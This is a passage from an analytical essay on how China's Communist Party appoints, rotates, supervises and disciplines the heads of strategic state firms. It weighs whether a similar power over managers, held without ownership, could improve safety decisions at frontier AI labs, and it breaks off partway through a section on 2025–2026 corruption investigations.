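# Power over managers without ownership: China's Party control of strategic firms and the leadership of frontier AI labs

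## The question and the argument behind it

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) chooses the people who run China's most important state companies, moves them between posts, monitors them, and can remove them. *State-Owned Enterprises and Elite Circulation in China* (Brødsgaard 2013) ranks this system of appointments as the most important of the mechanisms by which the Party controls large state companies. The arrangement raises the question of whether an outside body with similar power over the heads of private AI companies could get them to make safer decisions without buying or running the companies.

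The comparison is difficult because the Chinese state owns the Chinese companies. A body other than the shareholder picks their managers, but it does so within the same system that owns the companies, so this is not a case of power over managers without ownership.

### The Party and its strategic firms

The Party has governed China since 1949. It had just over 50 members at its founding in 1921, according to Newsgd, and nearly 101.29 million at the end of 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). Oxford Analytica's *Party will reassert control over business in China* describes the Party and the state as separate institutions, each with its own structure, but with overlapping memberships, since senior state officials almost always hold senior Party posts as well.

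Appointments connect the Party to state companies. The Party reserves the right to fill a long list of posts, known as the nomenklatura, and its central personnel office, the Organization Department, appoints or confirms the people who hold the top ones. Asia Society Policy Institute's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) puts the number of officials under the department's management at roughly 3,000, in ministries, provincial governments, universities and state companies. Officials in this system are usually called "cadres" in English, whether they run an oil company or a province.

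A central state firm is a company that China's central government owns. Outside finance, the government holds most of these companies through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as shareholder on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet. SASAC set up a new specialty-chemicals company on 2 December 2026, which brought its list to 101 firms, according to 证券时报's *中国特种化工集团组建 央企数量增至101家*. SASAC's announcement used the standard formula for this role, which Xinhua's *China sets up new central SOE in specialty chemicals* (2026) translates as performing "investor responsibilities".

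China's central state firms had combined assets of 99.3 trillion yuan (about $14.7 trillion) at the end of August 2026, according to 刘's *截至8月底，央企资产总额达99.3万亿元* (2026). They supply about 80% of the country's domestic crude oil output, 70% of its natural gas output and 60% of its electricity (每经网, *央企资产总额突破95万亿元*, 2026). The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 gives them a greater role in making defence equipment, producing energy and building backbone infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026).

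The core central state firms, about half of the total, matter most for the argument. *Personnel Power* (Leutert and Vortherms, 2021) counts 53 of them, and their top leaders hold a bureaucratic rank equivalent to vice-minister. Most of these firms operate in strategic sectors with restricted competition, such as defence, petroleum, electricity, aviation and telecommunications. A typical core firm is a holding company with as many as 100 to 200 subsidiaries, joint ventures and research institutes. SASAC wholly owns the holding company, but the Organization Department picks the company's Party secretary, general manager and board chairman. Below, "strategic firms" means these core firms.

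### Frontier labs and safety decisions

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the main American examples. Some are start-ups and some are divisions of much larger businesses, but private investors hold the shares in all of them.

California has written a version of the category into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. The act aims to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model could, for instance, help to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people,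 or do at least $1 billion in damage.

A safety decision is a lab's choice to train, test, pause, deploy internally, release or withdraw a model in view of the harm it could do. Someone has to decide whether to start a training run that will probably yield a more capable system, which dangerous abilities to test for, and what test result would be bad enough to stop the work. Someone must later decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. Many of these choices could hurt the lab's business, since a lab that waits may lose customers or its lead over a rival.

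Internal deployment is the least visible item on the list. A lab's staff may use a model for months before the public sees it, or use one that the public never sees. SB 53 treats this as a source of danger in its own right. According to the California Legislature, it requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

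The US federal government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as the five labs above and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism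 and police yourselves". An auditor hired by a company can tell its board that something is wrong, but hiring one does not change who picks the chief executive or who can dismiss him.

### Four kinds of power over a company

Discussions of who "controls" a company tend to run together four things that can sit in different hands.

Ownership means holding shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits. A retired teacher with a hundred shares in an electricity company is an owner. She collects a dividend and votes at the annual meeting, but she has no say in which turbines the company runs.

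The plant manager has operational control, the ability to decide what a firm does from day to day, but may not own any shares.

Personnel power is the authority to appoint, approve, move or remove the people who run an organisation. A minister who appoints the head of the national railway, for example, has this power. The term comes from Leutert and Vortherms, who use it only for state companies. They cite Austria, where ministries hold the main powers to appoint top managers in state firms.

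Supervisory leverage is the ability to change managers' decisions through consequences for them personally, without owning the firm or making its decisions. For example, a bank supervisor doesn't approve loans but can fine a banker or bar her from the industry. If fear for her career makes the banker lend more carefully, the supervisor has leverage over her.

People confuse the four because they so often occur together. A sole owner elects the board, the board hires the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company and can lose her job over how it does. Personnel power and supervisory leverage are especially easy to confuse, since dismissal is the most obvious personal consequence a manager can face. But someone can have one without the other. A minister who appoints a railway chief for a fixed seven years, with no right to dismiss him, has personnel power but very little leverage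 after the appointment. A supervisor who can fine bankers has leverage over them even without the power to choose or dismiss them.

Personnel power and leverage also require different evidence. A statute, company charter or Party rule usually shows whether a body has personnel power. Leverage exists only if managers behave differently because of that power, and written rules can't show whether they do.

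In a core central state firm, SASAC is the owner and the Organization Department has power over personnel. It is less clear who has operational control. Brødsgaard reports that the large central firms have gained considerable autonomy in business operations and investment, and often behave like "independent kingdoms". But the Party also acts inside each firm through a Party committee, its leading body there, which considers major decisions before the board does. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* concludes, from official documents and interviews, that the Party has consolidated its dominance over decision-making procedures in state firms as well as over appointments.

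The split between SASAC and the Organization Department also seems less dramatic on closer inspection. If a conglomerate's finance department held the shares of every subsidiary while its personnel department chose who ran them, nobody would say that the personnel department had power without ownership. The Chinese arrangement is somewhat looser, because Party and state are formally separate and the Party is not the registered shareholder. Still, SASAC and the Organization Department answer to the same national leadership, so SASAC is unlikely to fight the Party's choice of chairman. A private lab's shareholders might well fight a choice made for them by an outside body.

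State companies outside China present the same problem. Leutert and Vortherms arrange national systems for choosing these companies' executives along a spectrum. At one end, in countries such as Germany and Norway, company boards select the executives. In South Africa, boards choose them subject to final approval by the state. In South Korea, the president appoints the heads of state firms directly, and in Qatar and Bahrain, members of the ruling family appoint them and sometimes take the jobs themselves. The state's power over managers varies widely across these systems, but ownership hardly varies because every firm is a state firm, so evidence about personnel power without ownership has to come from private companies.

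### The argument in five premises

The case for carrying something like the Party's power over to AI labs rests on five premises.

1. The Party steers strategic firms mainly through power over their managers.
2. That power changes what the firms do, including on safety.
3. Someone could hold that power without owning the firm.
4. The leaders of frontier labs make the safety decisions, and they would respond to such a power.
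5. Whoever held the power would use it for safety.

The conclusion is that such a power would improve the safety decisions of frontier labs, without ownership or operational control.

Leutert and Vortherms summarize the reasoning behind premise 1 as "control the leader, control the SOE" (state-owned enterprise). Executives decide whether and how to respond to state directives, and they can create or abolish departments and shift money and staff between them. Whoever chooses the executives therefore has some influence over all of this. The word "mainly" in the premise matters because the state can also steer a company it owns by other means, including its votes as shareholder, and the Party has its committees. The sections "How the Party appoints, moves and removes the heads of strategic firms" and "How the Party supervises managers between appointments" test the premise.

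Premise 2 needs evidence that power over managers changes how firms act, including on safety, which in an oil company or a power station means fires, explosions and deaths at work. This evidence is needed because the Organization Department could replace a chairman every year without changing how the company operates. The section "Whether power over managers changes what firms do" covers this question.

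The difficulty about state ownership affects premise 3. If the power works only where the state is also the owner, a government would have to nationalise the labs before using it, and the conclusion could no longer include the words "without ownership". Two kinds of evidence could help. The first is the Party's position in private Chinese companies, covered in "What the Party can do in firms the state does not own". At Tencent, for example, eleven members of the Party organisation were executives or heads of major departments, according to CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*. The second comes from banking and defence regulators outside China, who routinely deal with private managers, and is covered in "How regulators elsewhere approve and remove private managers".

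Premise 4 makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. A chief executive might respond readily to outside pressure but not have the final say on a release, if a founder, a board or a large investor has it. Or he might have the final say but not much mind losing his job. "Who holds power over the leaders of frontier AI labs" covers who decides. "Why lab leaders differ from Party-appointed managers" covers whether people with other careers and sources of wealth would respond as cadres do.

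The first four premises don't cover what the body holding this power would want. An official who can make a lab's chief executive delay a dangerous model can presumably also make him hurry one, to beat a foreign rival or to please a minister. Premise 5 is the assumption that the holder would want safety and would recognise it in a particular case. "A limited power over lab leaders, tested on hard cases" tests that assumption against a narrower version of the power, and "What the Chinese case does and does not support" returns to the argument as a whole.

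## How the Party appoints, moves and removes the heads of strategic firms

### The reserved posts

*Big Business and Cadre Management in China* (Brødsgaard and Beck, 2021) defines the nomenklatura to include both officials the Party appoints directly and those whom another body may propose, transfer or release only with the Party's approval. The Party can therefore let a ministry or a company look for candidates and still make the final decision. The Organization Department manages the central list for the Central Committee, the Party's assembly of fewer than 400 senior members. Brødsgaard counted about 3,500 posts on the list in 2013, while the more recent estimate is 3,000.

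The chairman and general manager of a core firm usually fill its three reserved posts between them, because the chairman of a central state firm must also serve as its Party secretary. *Eldest Sons of the Republic* (Liu, 2025) describes this rule as a way to reduce conflict between companies and the government and to strengthen the Party's oversight.

Every post carries an administrative rank. China's civil service has 27 ranks, from office worker to president. The head of a core firm isn't a civil servant, but his vice-ministerial rank matches that of a provincial vice-governor, so the department can move him between a company, a ministry and a province without promoting or demoting him. The Party has announced in several documents that it was ending ranks for company executives, according to Brødsgaard and Beck, but the ranks have survived. Rank also affects when executives retire, since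 vice-ministers must retire at 60 and ministers at 65. The department doesn't strictly enforce the lower limit. Leutert and Vortherms found that the most common retirement age among heads of core firms was 63.

Published counts of the core firms differ mainly because they describe different years. Liu counts 39 in 1999 and 50 in March 2018, while Brødsgaard gave 53 in 2013 and Brødsgaard and Beck gave 46 in 2021. Mergers account for much of the decline. New companies increase the number of central firms, though not necessarily of core firms. *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组* (江, 2026) names two central firms that the government formed in 2025. The latest of these counts is five years old, so "around fifty" is the most precise figure one can safely give for 2026.

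### Why the owner does not choose the leaders

Before 2003 no single body acted as owner of the central firms. Liu lists the agencies that shared this role after a government reorganisation in 1998. The State Planning Commission decided on investment projects, the State Economic and Trade Commission oversaw operations, and the Ministry of Finance registered the assets. The personnel offices of the Party and the government and a special committee for large enterprises together appointed the firms' leaders. SASAC took over most of these functions when the government created it in 2003.

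The single shareholder that the central government created for its firms didn't get the right to choose the leaders of the most important ones. Leutert and Vortherms describe this as a political compromise, which followed a debate in the 1990s and early 2000s over how the government should manage its assets. In the decade before the compromise, the Organization Department had proposed its own methods for keeping the Party involved in company decisions. The compromise allowed the government to create the shareholder without the Party giving up the top posts.

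SASAC has much more power over the lower-ranked half of the central firms, whose leaders it picks itself. In November 2026 it named a new Party secretary and chairman at each of three companies, including China National Building Material, according to 新华网's *14户中央企业28名领导人员职务任免* (2026). It only "nominated" candidates for deputy general manager, presumably so the company's board could make the formal appointment.

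In core firms SASAC still appoints outside directors, as shareholders usually do. In August 2026 it appointed three at State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, and one each at the oil company Sinopec and at China Aerospace Science and Technology, according to 新华网's *央企人事丨9户中央企业外部董事职务变动* (2026). SASAC can fill seats on State Grid's board but can't choose its chair. Downs and Meidan (2011), in *Business and Politics in China*, conclude that the Party's power of appointment outweighs SASAC's authority over the oil companies, even though SASAC had begun to collect dividends and link executives' pay to results.

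Each year SASAC also grades the top executives of every central firm, including those it doesn't choose, from A to E against economic targets based on the previous year's results. The grade determines their pay relative to a fixed baseline. In 2009, SASAC and the Organization Department issued a trial scheme that gave half the weight to operating performance and the rest to "political quality", unity and cooperation, and "work-style image". Leutert and Vortherms found little public information on how the department uses the grades when deciding an executive's next job.

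Their statistics suggest that performance and connections both help leaders keep their jobs. They followed 243 leaders of core firms from 2003 to 2017 and measured each firm's performance by the return on assets of its largest listed subsidiary. Leaders of better-performing firms were more likely to stay in office. So were leaders with a patron, which the study defined as a superior who was in charge when they got the job and was still in place. The department doesn't publish the reasons for its decisions.

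### From vacancy to announcement

The chairman of China Resources, a large conglomerate and one of the core firms, was replaced in July 2026. The early stages of such an appointment happen in private, before the public learns of it. The Organization Department keeps files on everyone at vice-ministerial level and above and uses them to prepare recommendations. It also has SASAC's grades. A retired minister-level official told Leutert and Vortherms that the department sometimes asks officials what they would like to do next. The department then nominates someone, and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership of about two dozen people, ratifies the choice.

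On 23 July China Resources called its middle and senior managers to a meeting, where an official from the Organization Department announced a decision by the "Party centre", the national leadership. Wang Haimin replaced Wang Xiangming as chairman and gave up the chairmanship of another state company, China Travel Service in Hong Kong. 中国新闻周刊's *中央决定：华润集团董事长调整* (2026), citing the company's website, reports the closing statement that the appointments and removals would now proceed according to the relevant laws and articles of association. The steps that company law requires therefore came after the Party had made its decision and told the managers.

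The following day, the department used almost the same words to announce a new general manager at China Electronics, another state conglomerate. He had been a deputy general manager at China Aerospace Science and Technology, according to 泉州网's *中央决定，三人职务调整* (2026). These announcements match the division of work that scholars described for the 2000s and 2010s, so the arrangement still operates in practice, though the announcements don't show whether the written rules have changed.

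The top post at China Resources was never vacant, because the department announced the departure and the replacement together. SASAC, by contrast, announced the retirement of China National Building Material's chairman on 11 September 2026, according to 新华网's *央企人事丨17户中央企业23名领导人员职务任免* (2026), and named his successor, the company's general manager, 74 days later.

The people who get these jobs have usually spent decades in one industry and sometimes in one company. Liu found that the average age of newly appointed heads of central firms rose from 50.8 in the first term of Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, to 56.3 in the first term of his successor, Xi Jinping. The share with a doctorate rose from 18.0% to 26.3%, while the share who had also held posts outside state companies fell from 39.5% to 24.2%. Liu takes this as evidence that the Party has come to value business expertise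 over political credentials, even under a leader known for tightening political control.

### Rotation and removal

In April 2011 the Party moved the heads of two of China's three big oil companies and a senior executive of the third within a week. Su Shulin left Sinopec to become acting governor of Fujian province. Fu Chengyu left the offshore producer CNOOC to run Sinopec, and Wang Yilin, a deputy at CNPC, the largest of the three, took over CNOOC. Downs and Meidan compare this with ExxonMobil and Shell, where boards, outgoing chief executives and senior managers select the next leader. They also note that the Chinese executives initially kept their old positions in the companies' listed subsidiaries, so Fu was running one oil company while sitting on the board of a rival. The moves broke several stock-exchange rules.

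They think Su's move is best explained by patronage and the Party's habit of testing future national leaders in the provinces. They give more weight in the cases of Fu and Wang to a wish to improve corporate governance and manage competition among the three companies. Part of the aim was to limit the power of the "number one boss", since a chairman who has spent his whole career in one firm can turn it into a private domain.

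In a similar but more recent rotation, in June 2024, three central firms exchanged leaders: the head of China Electric Equipment went to the drug company Sinopharm, the head of Sinopharm to China Logistics, and the head of China Logistics to China Electric Equipment. Bao (2024), in *The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) Announces Personnel Changes*, reports that the swap was part of the year's largest reshuffle, which covered 21 people at 12 firms. But SASAC announced the swap, which suggests that these were lower-ranked firms whose leaders SASAC chooses. If so, SASAC was rotating managers as the firms' owner, and the case is weak evidence for any separate power of the Organization Department.

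Miao Wei's career shows that the department, unlike SASAC, can move executives from firms into Party and government posts. In 1999 Miao was general manager and Party secretary of the carmaker Dongfeng Motors. In 2005 he became Party secretary of the city of Wuhan and joined the Party leadership of the surrounding province, Hubei. He moved to Beijing in 2008 as a vice-minister of industry and information technology, and became the minister in 2010. Liu points out that leaving Dongfeng didn't raise his rank. Under the civil-service rules, a state-firm executive who enters government must first take a post at his existing level before he can be promoted, so Miao needed the sideways move to reach the ministry.

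Few careers follow that path. Leutert and Vortherms recorded what happened to each leader of a core firm in each year from 2003 to 2017, a total of 1,232 "leader-years". The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| What happened that year | Leader-years | Share of all leader-years | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the same post | 1,062 | 86.2% | – |
| Retired | 70 | 5.7% | 41.2% |
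| Moved to another central state firm | 45 | 3.7% | 26.5% |
| Moved to central or local government | 42 | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Removed for corruption | 11 | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Died in post | 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Open punishment is rare. Only two people in the dataset moved down to a lower-ranked firm, and the department more often sends a poor performer to a less important post at the same rank. Some retirements may also be disguised removals, since about a tenth of those who retired did so before 60, and officials sometimes retire early to avoid a corruption inquiry. An outsider therefore can't tell just from how a departure is labelled how often the department removes someone for poor performance.

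### Promotion as an incentive

Liu argues that the Party motivates the heads of different firms with different rewards. The study covers everyone who led a central firm under SASAC between March 2003 and March 2018, 274 cases involving 211 people, some of whom led more than one firm. It separates out the firms that Chinese writers call the "eldest sons of the Republic". Liu counts a firm as an eldest son if SASAC lists its main business among the "key industries and sectors" tied to national security and its leader has vice-ministerial rank. Sixty-two firms met both conditions.

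The reasoning comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. High pay for results works well when a manager has one goal that the employer can measure. A state oil company has to make a profit, but also secure supplies, support employment and carry out national projects. If its chairman's pay depends on profit alone, he has a reason to neglect the other goals. A career reward given years later, based on his whole record, should distort his effort less.

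The leaders' later careers fit this account. Heads of eldest-son firms moved to Party or government posts at nearly six times the rate of other heads. In Hu's first term, 25.6% of departing leaders of eldest-son firms made such a move, against 7.4% of those leaving other firms. In Xi's first term, the figures were 41.0% and zero. Paid positions after retirement, such as independent directorships at other state companies, showed the opposite pattern. In Xi's first term, 41.7% of the leaders from other firms received one, compared with none from eldest-son firms.

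The evidence for promotion is better than the evidence for salary. Liu infers the salary incentive largely from these post-retirement positions and doesn't compare what the two groups earned in office. The heads of eldest-son firms are also well paid. State Grid's chairman earned 900,000 yuan a year, compared with about 120,000 for a government official of the same level.

The sixfold gap is also hard to interpret because 62 of the 63 firms with vice-ministerial rank were security-related. Comparing eldest sons with other firms is therefore very nearly the same as comparing high-ranking with low-ranking executives. People with vice-ministerial rank may be better candidates for senior government posts, whatever their company makes. Looking separately at the leaders of the 11 security-related firms with the lower rank would help show whether rank or the firm's security role explains the gap.

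Liu's percentages seem inconsistent with other published promotion rates, which run from 0.35% to 4.24%, mainly because researchers define promotion differently. Liu counts any move into a Party or government department, even at the same rank. The 4.24% rate, from a Chinese study of 2008 to 2011, includes appointments to higher-level state firms and covers executives of both ranks. *The Political Mobility of China's Central State-Owned Enterprise Leaders* (Leutert 2018) counts only formal rises in rank. Its rate of 0.35% amounts to three promotions in 864 leader-years from 2003 to 2012. Miao's move to Wuhan in 2005 is a promotion by Liu's definition but not by Leutert's.

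The denominators also differ. In the table above, 3.4% of leaders moved into government in an average year, but these moves made up about a quarter of all departures. Liu divides by departures and so gets much larger numbers from similar careers.

The same confusion affects a dispute over whether the "revolving door" between state business and politics exists. Leutert concluded that a top post was most often a "one-way exit" to retirement. Brødsgaard and Beck disagree. They studied 261 state-firm executives who had attended a training course run by Cambridge University and Copenhagen Business School, and found that 20 later moved to leading Party or government posts. They compared this with 23 such moves in Leutert's study, which they describe as covering 862 cadres. But Leutert's 862 observations are years of service, and one person can account for several. If her leaders averaged five years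 each, as those in the later dataset did, there were about 170 of them, and roughly 13% moved into politics. About 8% of the trainees did, even though the Organization Department had specially selected them, so the two sets of data don't really conflict.

Rarity matters for premise 1 because a reward that almost nobody gets may not motivate anyone. Formal promotion straight from the company is that rare. Leutert and Vortherms put the rate at 0.4% for heads of core firms between 2003 and 2012, against 4.0% for executive vice-governors of the same rank. A sideways move into government is more realistic, and it brings a chance of ministerial rank and five more years of work. But age rules it out for many. The 20 trainees who entered politics did so at an average age of 53, whereas the average new head of a central firm in Xi's first term was 56. An ambitious deputy of 48 therefore has good reason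 to think about what the department wants, while a chairman of 58 probably cares more about reaching retirement without trouble.

Promotion may not be mainly a reward. In *Political promotion of CEOs of state-controlled firms in China*, Xu, Hu and Tihanyi argue that the government uses it to move scarce managerial talent to where it best serves the government's objectives, even though this somewhat hurts the company that loses its chief. If they are right, the careers in Liu's data would look much the same, since a government that needs people who can run large projects would look first in aerospace and oil. Executives' acceptance of these moves also doesn't prove that they want them. A transfer to government usually means a large pay cut, and Brødsgaard and Beck write that executives have no choice but to accept the department's authority.

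### What a shareholder could do anyway

A sole owner such as SASAC has considerable power over a company's managers even without a political party. It can appoint the board and have the board dismiss the chief executive. It can set his pay and tie it to annual targets, as SASAC does with its grades. An owner of several companies can also rotate managers among them, as SASAC apparently did in 2024. Apart from the stock-exchange rules, a common owner could even have made the 2011 exchange of managers between rival oil companies. Of the 170 departures in the table, 126 were retirements, transfers between state firms or removals for corruption, all of which an ordinary owner could have brought about.

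The 42 moves into government are different because neither SASAC nor a private shareholder could appoint an executive to a post such as governor of Fujian. The Organization Department can put an executive forward for such a post because it also handles appointments in ministries and provinces, and because a common system of ranks connects all these jobs. The 42 cases also understate the effect, since the prospect of a government post may influence people who never get one.

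The department's hold on an executive also continues after he leaves the company. A chief executive dismissed by an ordinary owner can work for someone else. Leutert and Vortherms knew of no head of a core firm who had later taken a formal position in a private company. Almost everyone who leaves these jobs either works for the state again or takes no further job, and the same department has a say over most senior state posts. This power comes from the Party's control of careers, and owning shares in the company wouldn't provide it.

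Premise 1 is that the Party steers strategic firms *mainly* through power over their managers. The appointments show that the Organization Department decides who leads these firms, but not how much of the steering depends on its control of careers and how much any sole owner could have done. SASAC uses its shareholder votes to support the department's choices, so outsiders rarely see the two powers conflict and can't easily compare them. The closest comparison is between the core firms and the lower-ranked central firms, where SASAC, as owner, chooses the leaders itself. Liu's figures show that the two groups of executives have very different careers, but the study didn't examine whether their companies perform differently.

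## How the Party supervises managers between appointments

After the Organization Department picks a chairman, he may stay in the job for years. During that time, the Party supervises him through two other bodies. The firm's Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. Discipline inspectors, who answer to the Party's headquarters rather than the firm, look for misconduct and can detain managers.

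### The Party committee and the board

The Party's Central Committee set out the main rules in its *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises* (2019). These rules bind companies that the state wholly owns or in which it has absolute control. Companies it controls through a smaller stake follow them "in light of actual conditions".

A firm's Party members elect an ordinary Party committee of five to nine people for a five-year term. The core firms generally have a "Party group" instead, which the Central Committee has to approve. The regulations give both bodies the same role in business decisions, so "Party committee" refers to both here.

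The Party committee and the board share members by design. Committee members can join the board and the management, and directors and managers who belong to the Party can join the committee. The general manager, if a Party member, generally serves as deputy secretary under the chairman. Central firms have another deputy secretary who works full-time on Party affairs and usually sits on the board without holding a management job. Committee members who become directors must carry out the committee's decisions on the board.

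In *Firm Control*, Leutert (2018) found that by the end of 2017 the same person was chairman and Party secretary in more than 90% of the core firms. Under Hu Jintao, it had been more common for the general manager to be Party secretary, partly because many core firms had no board at the top of the group until the early 2010s. Leutert argues that joint posts centralise authority, since fewer people inside the firm can block an instruction from above. They also complicate supervision, because the chairman leads the committee that is supposed to supervise him.

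### One investment decision, step by step

Suppose the managers of a power company, one of the core firms, want to spend 30 billion yuan on a nuclear power station. They draft a proposal and check it against the company's list of matters that go to the Party committee. Every firm must draw up such a list, and a project this large would be on it.

The committee meets first. Under the regulations, it should consider questions of "principle" and direction in large investments, such as whether the station fits national energy plans, and leave the commercial details to others. The regulations list major matters of production safety separately, so the committee should also discuss any serious safety questions about the station.

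The proposal then goes to the board for a formal decision. If four of the nine directors sit on the committee, those four must follow its line. The other five, including the outside directors whom SASAC appointed, can vote against the proposal. But if the committee had opposed the station, the chairman, who is also the committee's secretary, would probably never have put the proposal to the board. The committee therefore has something close to a veto, although the regulations describe its role as discussion and leave the formal decision to the board or the managers.

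After the vote, the managers sign contracts and start building. Discipline inspectors pay particular attention to the bidding for those contracts.

The chairman and the general manager take part in nearly every step. They may have approved the draft, and they attend both the Party committee meeting and the board meeting. The committee's contribution depends on whether its members behave differently there than in the boardroom, perhaps because they are thinking of the Party superiors who will decide their next jobs.

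### Writing the Party into company charters

The Party had committees in state firms long before 2019, but company charters seldom gave them a formal role. In 2015 it began a "party-building" policy that required state firms to amend their charters. The government was then bringing more private investors into state firms, and the Party wanted to keep its influence over those firms. SASAC later published a template, which *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) breaks down into ten provisions.

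The study covers all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. It draws on their disclosures and on the charter of every company that amended its charter to add provisions on the Party's role between 2015 and 2018. The policy was compulsory for the 1,008 state firms, but 105 of them (about 10%) had adopted none of the provisions. Of the 2,438 private firms, 143 (nearly 6%) had adopted some, even though the policy didn't apply to them and nobody in government had publicly asked them to.

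The table gives the share of amending firms that adopted each provision.

| Type | Provision | State firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Follow the Party's constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Symbolic | Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Symbolic | Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Decisions | Board consults the committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Decisions | Management consults the committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
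| Personnel | Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Personnel | Set up a discipline inspection committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Personnel | Top executives also sit on the Party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Personnel | Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Personnel | Full-time deputy Party secretary | 27.4% | 3.5% |

These figures differ from SASAC's September 2017 announcement, reported by Leutert, that all 98 of its central firms had amended their charters, because the two cover different companies. SASAC meant the parent companies, which it wholly owns. Lin and Milhaupt studied listed companies, which have outside shareholders, and many of which are subsidiaries of those parents. Of the 344 listed companies that the central government controlled, 44 had adopted no such amendments.

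The Party needed shareholders' votes to write its powers into company charters, because a charter amendment requires a two-thirds majority at a shareholders' meeting. The state was certain to win where it was the only shareholder, but outside shareholders could block an amendment if they held enough shares. In January 2017 Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled property company, put its amendment to a vote and lost. SASAC then suspended votes on these amendments at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The Tianjin company tried again in May and won almost unanimously.

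### Influence and display

Lin and Milhaupt conclude that the Party and the state have less control over state firms than people commonly assume. The 10% of firms that didn't comply are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because some managers may have resisted but others may have lacked the votes, and for a time SASAC itself told companies to wait. The study's statistics fit a lack of votes. Each additional percentage point of shares held by the second- to tenth-largest shareholders lowered a state firm's chance of amending its charter by about 0.2 percentage points, while each additional point held directly by the state raised it by about the same amount.

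The choice of provisions is more informative, because a firm that only wanted to please officials could have copied the whole template with no obvious downside. Many state firms instead accepted the symbolic provisions and left out those that would bring the Party into daily management. State firms with a second listing in Hong Kong or abroad were as likely as others to amend their charters, but they adopted about 1.2 fewer provisions on average, with most of the difference in the personnel group. Chen and Lin (2021), in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, found similar reluctance among Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong. Fewer than a third adopted Party provisions early, and those that did were more willing to accept a Party body or consultation than control over personnel.

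A firm might consult its Party committee without saying so in its charter. Lin and Milhaupt checked the state firms that hadn't amended their charters and found only three that already consulted the committee first, and 14 in which the chairman was also Party secretary. But they relied on public documents, which would miss an informal conversation before a board meeting.

Among private firms, the amendments seem mostly symbolic. Nearly all the private adopters promised to follow the Party's constitution, but going by the table's percentages, only about 53, or 2% of all listed private firms, agreed to consult a Party committee before board decisions. Just seven provided for the chairman to be Party secretary. Having a director or chief executive with a background in government or the Party raised a private firm's chance of adopting any amendment by nearly three percentage points, a large increase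 given the average of 6%, but had little effect on which provisions it adopted.

Private firms in which the state directly held more shares adopted more of the personnel provisions. The sample is small, and shareholding may not be the cause, since state investors may have chosen firms that were already close to the Party. Still, the private firms that gave the Party a formal say over their managers tended to be those it already partly owned through the state.

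### Discipline inspection

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection enforces the Party's rules on its members. It works with the National Commission of Supervision, a state body that investigates public officials, including managers of state firms. Together they station inspection groups inside the core firms. 中国新闻周刊's *14家中管企业纪检监察组，自办留置案件* (2026) counts 53 such groups.

A company's own discipline office helps its Party committee, while a stationed group supervises the committee on behalf of the commission in Beijing. But the group isn't fully separate from the company. An inspector told the magazine that the company pays the group's staff and holds their employment contracts, although the commission decides where they work.

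With approval, a group can question managers and place them in *liuzhi*, detention outside ordinary criminal procedure for serious cases of official misconduct. The group's head can approve many steps, but cases against the most senior managers under its authority need Beijing's approval. Groups at 14 firms, including the oil company CNPC, have run their own detention cases since 2025. Other groups work with local investigators, partly because many companies have no suitable place to hold people.

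The stationed group doesn't normally investigate the firm's chairman, because the commission handles officials of his class directly. Otherwise the group would have to investigate the most powerful person in the firm where it works. Leutert reports that the commission inspected two core firms in 2013, ten in 2014 and 43 in 2015. Corruption charges brought down twelve top executives of core firms in Xi Jinping's first term, compared with two in the ten years under Hu.

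### The investigations of 2025 and 2026

National figures show how active the inspectors are, but they don't separate company executives from other officials. In 2025 the authorities opened cases against 181 officials whom the Organization Department manages directly, and detained 47,000 people of all ranks (Yang, 2026, *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*). They publicly named only 65 of the senior officials under investigation that year (Yang, 2026, *No official exempt in anti-graft fight*). In the first half of 2026 they punished 74 officials of at least provincial or ministerial rank, more than in any full year from 2023 to 2025 (Caixin, 2026, *官方公布上半年“伏虎”成绩单 立案50人、处分74人再创新高*).

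Most people the inspectors deal with are treated more leniently. 新京报's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年上半年全国纪检监察机关监督检查审查调查情况* (2026) reports about 843,000 instances across all sectors in the same half-year. Of these, 50.4% ended in the mildest category, which covers criticism and warnings, and 4.3% in the most serious, for suspected crimes.

Press counts give a better idea of what happens in central state firms:

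- In October 2026 alone, investigators opened cases against at least 15 people in important posts at central firms, according to 中国新闻周刊.
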